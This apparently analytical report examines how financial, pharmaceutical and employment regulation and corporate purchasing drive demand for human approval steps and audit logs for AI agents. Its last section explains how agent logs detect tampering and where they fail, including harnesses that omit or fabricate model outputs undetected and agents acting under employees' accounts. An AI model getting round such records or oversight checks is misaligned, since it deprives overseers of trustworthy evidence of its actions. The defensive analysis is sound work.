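The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight, requires a qualified supervisor to review a firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. The supervisor can do this after the trade and can focus on riskier transactions. The rules for advertising are stricter, and in most cases a supervisor must approve a message before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A firm whose agent emails 5,000 customers about a new fund therefore needs an approval step, but it may need only to check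 a sample of the agent's replies to individual customers afterward.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) devotes a section to AI agents for the first time. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*, the risks it lists include agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their authority or are hard to audit. For generative AI more broadly, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) highlights logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly check for errors or bias.

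Law firms disagree somewhat on how much weight FINRA's 2026 oversight report carries. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a broker's supervision and recordkeeping duties change materially once an AI system can take actions. DLA Piper (2025) takes the report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, or else modified quality-control testing. DLA Piper's reading seems safer, since FINRA's annual reports describe findings and practices and don't create new rules. FINRA has named agents that trade without human sign-off as a risk, but any breach would be of the older supervision rule.

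The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep ledgers and trade records for six years and most business communications for three, far longer than the AI Act's six months. Since 2023, brokers have been able to choose between storage that nobody can alter and a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change, with enough detail to restore the original.

But the rule covers listed types of record, such as an order or an email to a customer. It doesn't list an agent's prompts or the documents the agent consulted before placing the order. A broker could probably keep the order for years and delete the material that would explain it, unless that material is also a listed type. FINRA's suggestion about prompt logs would fill the gap, but it isn't binding. The SEC has meanwhile stepped back from technology-specific rules in this area. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest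 in the predictive tools that brokers and investment advisers use.

### Banks have guidance that leaves agents out

From 2011, US bank regulators expected banks to have someone independent test and challenge the statistical models they relied on, such as those used to score borrowers. Three regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing fast, so it does not cover an AI agent that makes lending decisions. Even for the models it does cover, the guidance isn't enforceable, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

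Agents are still subject to the general expectations on risk management and governance that apply to all of a bank's work, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who described examiners asking about human oversight and kill switches. One source said that AI came up in every examination. By October, regulators were asking more pointed questions, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They wanted to know how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and whether banks can track and audit agents' decisions.

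On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for such questions. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the framework, using the US government's new name for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC used AI to prepare the document and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

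Much of the OCC's AI supervisory framework would be relevant to a bank that runs our invoice agent. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) names payment agents among the uses that may get closer attention. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists human approval of consequential decisions among the controls for banks to consider, along with records good enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights a more demanding test of whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene, which a clerk with ten seconds per payment would struggle to pass.

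The framework creates no new requirements. It has four illustrative risk tiers but attaches no fixed controls to any of them, so it doesn't prescribe an approval step even for a payment agent in the highest tier. A bank's incentive to add one comes from examinations, because few banks will want to tell an examiner that an agent moves customers' money without human approval, even if no rule on agents forbids it.

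### Senior managers in the UK

UK financial regulation holds individuals responsible more directly. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

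Suppose an AI agent at a UK bank sends 3,000 customers the wrong mortgage terms, and the chief operating officer is responsible for the process. She would have to explain how she satisfied herself that the agent was fit for the job, who was monitoring it and what she did when complaints came in, but she wouldn't need to have approved the letters herself. Good records would help her, as would an approval step if it had worked. Approval by an overloaded junior employee might count against her, because it would suggest that she knew the letters needed checking and didn't provide a proper check.

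It is still unclear which steps count as reasonable when a firm uses an agent. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The government and the regulators have been consulting since July 2025 on a lighter version of the regime, so some details are likely to change.

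### Medicines and the signature that belongs to one person

Drug factories have stricter rules about who signs. If an agent reads the temperature logs and tablet weights for a batch and recommends releasing it, US manufacturing rules still require the factory's quality unit to review and approve the production records before the batch goes out. When automated equipment performs a significant step, the batch record must identify the person who checked that step.

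The US Food and Drug Administration's 1997 rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, governs how the factory does this on a computer. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may use it. The signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as "review" or "approval". The system must also keep a time-stamped audit trail of every entry and change without hiding the earlier version, and the factory must keep that trail as long as the record itself.

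An agent can't sign because it isn't an individual, so US law requires drug factories to have both a human approval step and an audit trail for batch release, however good the agent becomes. Part 11 records are better evidence of who signed than of how carefully they reviewed the batch. An inspector can establish that the quality manager approved a batch, and when, but would need other evidence to know whether she read more than the agent's summary.

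The European Commission's draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines is stricter. The draft, on which the Commission consulted between July and October 2025, would keep generative AI and large language models out of critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it allows only models that always give the same output for the same input. In less critical uses, a qualified person would have to make sure a language model's output is suitable.

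If the Commission adopts that text, no agent in Europe will make batch decisions, so there will be no demand for an approval step on them. Under the draft, a factory that tests a model less thoroughly because a person will check its output must keep records of those checks, and may need someone to check every output. The draft is not binding, and the final wording could differ.

### California and decisions that people must make

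California has gone furthest in reserving decisions for people. Since January 2025, health insurers there have been barred from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may decide whether care is necessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

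An agent that processes requests for knee surgery can collect the scans and draft an answer, but it can't send a refusal until a clinician has made the decision. It is less clear how much the agent may approve alone. The ban on AI covers denials, delays and changes, but the same provision reserves decisions on medical necessity for clinicians without distinguishing approvals from denials. A newer law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

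On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on AI at work, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One of them, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* shows that the law's main duties apply whenever an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone. This makes it a little broader than a ban on firing people by AI alone, which is how commentators often describe it.

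Say the company that runs our invoice agent has an office in Sacramento, where a second agent recommends dismissing a clerk because her approvals are slow. A person must corroborate the recommendation, using the data behind it or other material such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer may not use the recommendation if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the clerk in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result. She can ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

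I think this approval step is better designed than most, because the law specifies what the reviewer has to do, what happens when the review fails, and that the employer must tell the person with the strongest motive to object. The word "primarily" is a weakness, since an employer can claim that the agent's recommendation was only one factor among several. The option of corroborating the output from the data behind it is another weakness. If the clerk was slow because she was the only one checking bank details properly, a manager who rereads the same timings will confirm the agent's mistake.

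The law is also much narrower than the bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring. SB 947 does not regulate a company's use of an agent to reject job applicants in California.

### The duties by type

The table sorts these rules by what they require and gives their status in November 2026. Some rules appear twice because they combine several duties. "Approval step" in the last column means a company would find it hard to comply without one.

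| What the rule demands | Rule | Status | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must decide | California's rule on medical necessity | In force since January 2025 | Approval step before care is refused, delayed or changed |
| A person must decide | California's SB 947 on dismissal and discipline | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Approval step where the employer relies mainly on AI |
| A person must decide | US rules on releasing drug batches, with Part 11 signatures | In force | Approval step for every batch |
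| A person must decide | FINRA's rule on advertising to retail investors | In force | Approval step before most mass messages |
| The approver must differ from the initiator | Segregation of duties under Sarbanes-Oxley controls | Act in force; COSO's AI guidance is voluntary | Approval step for exceptions and changed settings; a log for routine payments |
| Someone must supervise | FINRA's rule on reviewing transactions | In force | A log and later review |
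| Someone must supervise | UK Senior Managers Regime | In force, with reform under way | Records of reasonable steps; approval is optional |
| Someone must supervise | OCC framework for bank examiners | Issued in November 2026; creates no new duties | Pressure for both, with neither prescribed |
| Records must exist | SEC Rule 17a-4 | In force | A log only |
| Records must exist | Part 11 audit trails | In force | A log only |

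EU draft Annex 22 isn't in the table because its main effect would be to keep language models out of critical uses altogether.

The rules that clearly require an approval step cover refusing care, dismissing an employee, releasing a batch of medicine and issuing a mass advertisement. Most agents that companies buy do none of these. For an ordinary back-office agent such as ours, the strongest requirement is segregation of duties, which a company can meet by having people handle exceptions and control the agent's settings. Vendors can therefore expect nearly every kind of regulated customer to need a log, but far fewer to need software that waits for a person's approval.

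## How corporate buyers turn duties into product requirements

A bank's regulator has no direct authority over most of the companies that sell the bank software. The second premise, that duties reach vendors through purchasing, therefore depends on what the bank asks of its vendors. Regulators encourage banks to ask for help with compliance by leaving responsibility with the buyer. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has and which controls it needs, and it can hardly do this for a bought system without the vendor's help.

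### From the risk committee to the settings page

Suppose a listed company wants to buy an invoice agent. Its risk committee, the senior staff who decide which risks the company will accept, has to consider segregation of duties. It might write two rules that anyone could test a product against: the agent may not change a supplier's bank details, and a person must release any payment above £5,000.

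The purchasing team then sends vendors a questionnaire. Many companies use standard questionnaires, which can contain hundreds of questions, so that a vendor can prepare its answers once. The questions cover topics such as encryption, staff vetting and how quickly the vendor would report a breach. One is probably about whether the product logs what administrators do, and nearly every vendor can answer yes. The £5,000 rule is specific to this company, so vendors will hear about it only if someone adds a question.

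Vendors often answer with a certificate. A common one is a SOC 2 report (strictly an accountant's opinion), which covers a service provider's security controls and, if the provider chooses, matters such as confidentiality. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and when its systems should record events. A vendor could hold both and still sell an agent with no approval step, so the buyer cannot learn from either whether the product can stop before a payment of £5,001.

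Certificates specific to AI are also less common than general security ones. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), a survey by an industry body, found that 62 per cent of respondents used the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and 42 per cent used SOC 2. Among AI-specific frameworks, 21 per cent used ISO/IEC 42001 and 7 per cent used AIUC-1, which covers agents. Respondents reported the frameworks they used themselves, so the figures are only a rough guide to what they ask of suppliers.

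When auditing the company's accounts, the auditor will care more about a SOC 1 report, which covers a supplier's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. The report usually lists controls that the customer must operate for the supplier's controls to work. The vendor of an invoice agent might include "the customer reviews and releases payments above its limit" in that list. The company would then be responsible for operating the control that its committee's rule had led it to require from the vendor.

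The contract is a chance to be more specific. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) lists the terms that UK financial firms focus on when they negotiate with AI suppliers:

- audit and oversight rights
- transparency about training data, model behaviour and limitations
- data use and confidentiality
- incident management and resilience
- changes to the product and model updates
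- liability and remedies

The list doesn't include an approval step. "Oversight rights" probably means the customer's right to inspect the supplier, which doesn't help a clerk stop a payment. The term on model updates may matter more to her, because a new model could treat an invoice as matching when the old one would have sent it to her.

If the product supports approval limits, an administrator enters the limit, such as 5,000, on a settings page. To prevent the threshold creep that COSO warns about, the software must also record each change to the limit and restrict who can make one. Those two features may cost extra.

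Some agents never go through this process because nobody decides to buy them. The Cloud Security Alliance report warns that AI features inside software a firm already uses can bypass its supplier reviews, and 11 per cent of respondents didn't know whether their organisation used agents. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of 300 banking leaders, surveyed for the software company SAS, with Microsoft, said at least one language model at their bank had been developed or was running outside formal governance. SAS sells governance tools, so it benefits from an alarming figure, but the FCA found similar problems when it reviewed firms' practice in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had deployed AI before deciding how to govern it, and some had no formal process for approving its uses, which left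 gaps in their documentation.

### Clauses that governments use

Companies rarely publish their contracts, but governments publish the terms they want their own buyers to use. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission released updated model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The clauses are voluntary, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest.

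The drafters largely took the duties in the AI Act and put "The Supplier ensures" in front of them. Under the high-risk version, the supplier ensures that the system records events automatically while it operates, and that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risks. These promises bind the supplier from the date of the contract, while the corresponding duties in the Act don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A city council could also adapt them for an invoice agent, which the Act's high-risk duties don't cover. But the oversight clause is copied from Article 14, and neither text addresses the approval of individual actions. A council that wants a person to release each large payment has to write that into an annex itself.

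US government rules work similarly. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued one memo on how federal agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. Under the first, if an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. The second directs agencies to write contracts that let them meet such requirements and monitor the system after purchase. It exempts common commercial products in which AI is an embedded feature, so an agency that gets an AI agent through an office software update may never negotiate terms for it.

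Private buyers sometimes have even less choice about contract wording. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to include particular terms in contracts with technology suppliers. Contracts for critical functions must include inspection rights and an exit strategy, which is a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting the business.

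Firms seem to have responded. Nearly half of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents had changed their cloud strategy in the previous year, and 37 per cent of those, or about 18 per cent of all respondents, had introduced exit or contingency plans. The Alliance attributes this partly to DORA. But when it asked why firms had changed strategy, 51 per cent chose resilience and 50 per cent cost, against 38 per cent for regulation or rules on where data must stay. Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of UK firms had tested their exit plans. A law can evidently put a clause into thousands of contracts, but lawmakers have not written one for approval steps.

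### The lock costs more than the approval

Coding agents illustrate which features vendors charge for. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, launched with prompts that asked the user before it edited a file or ran a command. Both individuals and companies got these prompts, and users could relax them. An employer that doesn't want its developers to relax them needs central control, and Anthropic lets administrators impose settings that employees can't override. One of these settings disables the mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Only the Enterprise plan includes audit logs of what a company's staff do in Anthropic's Claude apps.

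So the approval step can be free, but a company pays to make it compulsory and to prove afterwards that it was. Regulated buyers probably have the most influence over these paid features, because a bank has much more use for locked settings than a lone developer who controls her own.

Vendors sometimes say that a feature is meant to help customers comply with the law. In July 2024 OpenAI announced an interface that gives ChatGPT Enterprise customers time-stamped records of their employees' conversations, and pitched it to heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. Customers can send the records to specialist archiving companies, which brokers already used for emails under the SEC's record-keeping rule. This is one of the clearer cases of a legal duty leading to a product feature, although the feature only keeps records and doesn't require approval for anything.

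Vendors are also starting to sell stronger proof of who approved an action. In 2026 IBM, the login company Auth0 and Yubico, which makes physical security keys, proposed a joint design that ties an agent's approval step to a verified person. When the agent reaches a sensitive action, it stops until a named employee confirms the request with her key. For our invoice agent, this would make it much harder for malware, or another agent with access to her account, to approve a payment in her name, though it wouldn't show that she had read the invoice.

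Companies seem to need a better way to tell an AI agent's activity from a person's. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 per cent of organisations surveyed couldn't clearly do so. Aembit, which sells identity controls for software, commissioned the survey.

Vendors can also lose the ability to charge extra for records. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of US officials, and the State Department noticed because it paid for Microsoft's more expensive logging. Many other customers had no such logs. After criticism and talks with the US cybersecurity agency, Microsoft agreed, without a new law on audit trails, to give ordinary customers more of these logs at no extra cost and to keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90.

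### How UK financial firms use agents

The best evidence on regulated buyers is an October 2026 survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It is the fourth survey of AI and machine learning that the Bank has run with the FCA, and it had 196 respondents. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey. The results may not represent the whole sector.

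Overall, 86 per cent of respondents used AI, compared with 75 per cent of 118 firms in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two figures aren't directly comparable because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed. The units also changed. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, made up 17 per cent of AI use cases. In 2026, generative AI made up 56 per cent of AI systems, and a bank can run several use cases on one system. Generative AI has surely spread a great deal in two years, but the difference between these percentages doesn't measure how much.

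Among the full-survey respondents, 80 per cent, or about 84 firms, had deployed agents. Most used them to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin adds that another 14 per cent planned to deploy agents within a year. Even counting these plans, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents expected agents to take actions such as approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments. Nearly all these firms seem to be well short of the observer level on the five-level scale that Mills uses.

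The survey is less encouraging about how firms check what they buy. Third-party products made up 39 per cent of AI systems and 53 per cent of those that firms rated highly material, meaning most important to the business. For highly material third-party systems, 81 per cent relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Lewis Silkin reports that 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24 per cent for third-party ones. A bank's confidence in an approval step it bought may therefore depend largely on the vendor's assurances.

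Firms also had stronger controls before launch than afterwards. Human approval was widespread, but this may well mean that a person approved the system before it went live, rather than its later actions. Ongoing monitoring and periodic reviews were much less common.

The figures for systems also depend heavily on a few large companies, since the top ten respondents accounted for 43 per cent of all AI systems and 62 per cent of the highly material ones. A small insurer with one chatbot has as much weight as a global bank in the 80 per cent figure, but almost none in the 53 per cent figure.

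### Why another survey found that 93 per cent give agents autonomy

Four months earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance reported that 93 per cent of financial firms with agents had given them some form of autonomy. Cybersecurity Dive kept the qualifier, writing "some level of" autonomy. CIO Dive later dropped it and described firms as "giving the agents autonomy", which makes it sound as if nearly all of those firms had given up control of them.

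The 93 per cent combines three answers. Of the firms with agents, 55 per cent have them perform tasks under active human oversight, 33 per cent let them act alone in low-risk situations within set limits, and 5 per cent let them act independently on critical matters. The remaining 7 per cent give agents no autonomy, so people make every decision.

An invoice agent that prepares payments for a clerk to release would probably fall into the 55 per cent, and therefore the 93 per cent. In the UK survey, the same agent would look like one that supports a human decision. Both descriptions are accurate, but a newspaper could report that firms are handing over control or that they aren't, depending on which description it used.

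| | Bank of England and FCA | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 105 UK financial firms (full survey) | 340 IT and security professionals worldwide |
| Use agents | 80% | 62% |
| Most autonomous category | "Broad autonomy": 2% of respondents | "High autonomy": 5% of those with agents, or about 3% of all respondents |

The surveys' results nearly match at the top of the scale but are harder to reconcile in the middle, where a third of the Alliance's agent users allow independent action in low-risk situations. The Alliance counted simple task-oriented bots as agents, and the most common use was customer service. A bot that resets passwords unaided might count as conditionally autonomous in its survey even if a UK firm wouldn't call it broadly autonomous. The Alliance also surveyed people who work in security, who may see agents that a firm leaves out of its official reply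 to its regulator. Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) discloses that Anjuna, which sells software for controlling agents, commissioned the survey.

A third survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) from CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, gives a lower figure for agents in serious use. According to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, over half of the firms surveyed were experimenting with agents, but only about 21 per cent had moved beyond pilots. The law firm thinks the firms beyond pilots are mostly fintechs (technology-led financial companies) with products built specifically for finance. These products have regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in, so firms trust them with more autonomy on repetitive tasks. Compliance features can evidently be a reason to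 remove an approval step as well as to add one.

### How much of the demand comes from regulation?

Regulation clearly has some effect on what financial firms buy and how fast. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three roundtables in late 2025 where firms discussed why their risk departments were cautious about AI. Possible reasons were that these departments wanted to be able to demonstrate compliance comprehensively and that they had too few people who understood AI. Several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits, partly because agents were making the idea of a human in the loop harder to apply. A firm that takes this view might spend more on compliance but buy agents with fewer approval steps.

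The SAS survey is indirect evidence that rules matter. In it, 63 per cent of the banking leaders said they would accept a model they couldn't explain if it performed better than one they could. If they meant it, banks without regulators would buy AI that is harder to explain. But the question was hypothetical, so their answers had no consequences, and someone willing to use an opaque model may still not let it move money without sign-off.

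The Cloud Security Alliance's respondents worried more about security than compliance. Asked to choose the three greatest security risks of using AI, 61 per cent picked leaks of sensitive data, 33 per cent excessive permissions for agents, 23 per cent lack of auditability and 16 per cent breaking a rule or policy. For their cloud security priorities over the next year, 48 per cent chose better control over identity and access, and 22 per cent chose maintaining compliance. The respondents were security professionals, and a survey of compliance officers might reverse the order. The categories also overlap. A firm that restricts what its agents can access might do so to prevent theft, satisfy its auditor or both, and would buy the same product in each case.

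Distrust of the technology is a third source of demand. In the same survey, 45 per cent named lack of trust in AI outputs as a barrier to adoption, ahead of the 36 per cent who named unclear regulation. Even without a legal duty, a finance director has reason to worry about software that sometimes invents things and has access to the bank account. Liability matters too, since a company that pays a fraudster usually bears the loss whether or not it has broken a rule. The engineering company Arup lost $25 million in 2024 when fraudsters impersonated its executives on a video call, and cases like that are reason enough for other companies to tighten their payment controls.

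Coding agents are probably the strongest evidence that regulation isn't the only reason for human approval. They had approval prompts from the start, for hobbyists as well as banks, and the AI Act has no high-risk category for them. Vendors added the prompts because an agent that deletes the wrong folder loses customers. Regulation looks more important for the features around the prompt, such as long retention periods, exports to an archive and settings that staff can't change. Regulated buyers would need these features even if everyone trusted the agent and it made no mistakes, whereas demand that comes from distrust should shrink as agents improve.

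### Comparing regulated and unregulated buyers

These surveys don't compare regulated and unregulated companies on the same questions about the same kind of agent, so the best available substitute is to compare financial firms with a broader sample. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, conducted with the research company Oxford Economics. Of their organisations, 41 per cent let agents make or approve material decisions, and 21 per cent let them initiate financial transactions. Fewer than 10 per cent of the UK financial firms expected agents to initiate payments, including those that only planned it.

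Financial regulation could explain the difference, but so could banks having more to lose. The two questions may also have meant different things to the people who answered them. A bank that lets an agent initiate payments may be letting it move customers' savings, while a furniture maker may be letting it reorder supplies. EY's sample also includes organisations with many duties of their own, and its respondents were senior leaders, who may not know exactly what their agents are allowed to do.

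In EY's survey, only 6 per cent of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of these, 54 per cent trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. EY notes that this is a correlation, but a company that can catch and reverse a bad payment plausibly feels less need to approve it beforehand. If a regulator pushes companies to buy better monitoring, they may therefore use fewer approval steps.

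Vendors already have better data than any of these surveys. When a company lists its shares in the United States, it becomes subject to Sarbanes-Oxley while its invoices and software stay much the same, so a vendor could check whether customers switch on approval limits and keep logs for longer around that time. Another test will be possible in December 2027, when the AI Act's duties begin to apply to hiring agents but not to invoice agents. A vendor that sells both could check whether its hiring customers lock their approval settings while its accounts customers leave theirs unchanged. The grace period for products already on sale would blur the result, so the comparison would be clearer with hiring agents launched after that date.

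## What an audit trail of an AI agent can prove

The third premise, that these features work, depends heavily on what a log can prove, because regulated customers need logs more often than approval steps. People use "audit trail" to mean three different things. An event log lists what happened and when. A decision record adds the circumstances of the human decision. Proof of authorisation shows that a particular person approved a particular action, and it has to come from a system the agent can't write to.

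### One disputed payment

If the fraudster's invoice had been for £8,000, the company's £5,000 rule would have required a person to release the payment. A full record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | £8,000 for invoice 4471, to an account ending 3092 | Event log |
| Times | Invoice arrived and agent matched it at 9.02; clerk approved at 11.40; bank paid at 12.00 | Event log |
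| Software | Version of the agent and of its language model | Event log |
| Rule applied | "A person releases payments above £5,000", version 6; result: send to a clerk | Event log |
| Evidence available | Order and delivery note match; supplier's account changed three days earlier, after an email | Decision record |
| Screen | Supplier's name, total and a green tick; no mention of the new account | Decision record |
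| Reviewer | Clerk 07, who could release, reject or hold; opened the item nine seconds before approving it | Decision record |
| Authorisation | Login server confirms that clerk 07 used her security key to approve £8,000 to the account ending 3092 | Proof of authorisation |
| Delegation | Finance manager lets the agent prepare any payment and release those up to £5,000, until 31 December | Proof of authorisation |

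When the supplier complains that it was not paid, the event log shows where the £8,000 went. The decision record shows that the clerk's screen left out the new account, but none of the nine fields records what she was thinking. If she says she was at lunch and somebody else used her computer, only the proof of authorisation can help check this, because the event log shows only a click under her name.

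An agent's own note that someone approved an action is weak evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the firm's authorisation server holds a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, which a signed-in user approved beforehand. For another, the only record is a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires the server's permission, so the second email violates the policy even though someone apparently approved it.

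Proposed log formats differ in how much information they require about people. *Agent Flight Recorder*, by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), includes the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the approver saw, which comes close to a decision record. *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif's (2026) proposal for an internet standard, requires fields for the agent's identity, action and outcome but leaves signatures optional. *Agentic process evidence*, by Kainan and Hershman (2026) of the software company JFrog, requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the list of reviewers optional, so a record can be valid without naming anyone who looked at the action.

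### How a log reveals tampering

Vendors often advertise "tamper-evident" logs, which usually rely on a hash function. This turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one digit of the text changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry and on the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

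Suppose the log has four entries for our invoice: arrival, match, approval and payment. The software computes h(1) from the arrival and an agreed starting value, h(2) from h(1) and the match, and so on. If an administrator later changes the approver's name in the third entry, anyone who recalculates h(3) will get a different code from the stored one. If the administrator overwrites h(3) as well, h(4) will no longer be correct, so hiding the edit requires recomputing every code from h(3) to the end of the log.

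Someone who alters a log protected by a plain chain of codes can recompute the codes in seconds. A secret key makes this harder, because he can't compute valid codes without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including deleting an entry from the middle and swapping two entries, and detected all 500 attempts. But the attackers in that test didn't have the key, which a company's own administrator might have. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a recorder for agents on personal computers and concedes that someone with full control of the machine can stop the recorder and rebuild the log.

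The usual remedy is to give an outsider a copy of the latest code. If the company emails it to its auditor every Friday, nobody can rewrite earlier entries without producing a code that differs from the auditor's. The auditor's copy also exposes deletions from the end of the log. If someone deletes the last 20 entries, the remaining ones still fit together, and only a person who holds a later code can tell that any are missing.

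Bindschaedler and colleagues measured both weaknesses on a simulated log of 10,000 entries. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and the plain chain caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later code depended on it. It also caught none of the cases in which an operator kept two versions of the log for different audiences. When they published summary codes on a public blockchain, they caught all of these cases too. They accept that a blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral third party. For an invoice dispute, emailing the codes to the auditor is probably enough.

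Zhang's recorder uses a related structure, a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then repeats this with the resulting codes until one remains. To show that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the company needs to provide only 14 codes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. An auditor could check the disputed payment this way without seeing any other supplier's invoices.

### Events that never reached the log

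A hash chain protects the record the software wrote from undetected changes, even if that record is incomplete or false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and also writes its record. They made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing hashes of agent records on a blockchain, likewise limits its claim to the records' integrity and timing, and excludes whether they are true or were authentically captured.

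Records can also omit actions without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a popular harness, exactly as released, and in 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved records lacked tool calls the model had made. Of all 365 records they hadn't altered, only 33 were misleading, nearly all from SWE-agent, but a reader couldn't have told which ones. Among the 16 agent frameworks they examined, they found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

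A second log, kept outside the harness and compared with the harness's record in both directions, helped detect alterations. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The company that hosts the language model can provide a further check. Its stored copies of 708 model calls matched the second log exactly.

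The bank keeps its own log of payments, which the accounts department can match against the agent's log every day. If a payment appears only in the bank's log, the agent never recorded it. If it appears only in the agent's log, it probably never went out. But the bank has no record of what was on the clerk's screen, so the fields about human review are the hardest to check from outside, unless the company runs the approval screen on a separate system that stores what it displayed.

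Missing entries also make a claim about oversight much easier to disprove than to support, as Zhao points out. If the company claims that a person releases every payment above £5,000, one £8,000 payment without an authorisation disproves the claim, provided the authorisation log is complete. To support the claim, the company has to match every such payment on the bank's list to an authorisation. If it has lost an hour of authorisations, Zhao would have the auditor call the affected payments undecidable and name the missing record rather than report a violation.

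### Whose authority did the agent use?

All this assumes that the log distinguishes the agent from the clerk. Companies sometimes let an agent work through an employee's account because it is quick to set up. Every entry then carries the same account name, and an auditor who finds a payment by "clerk 07" can't tell whether the clerk or the agent made it. In Zhao's example, the mail server shows four emails from an account while the agent's log has three, and the fourth stays unexplained because a person might have sent it.

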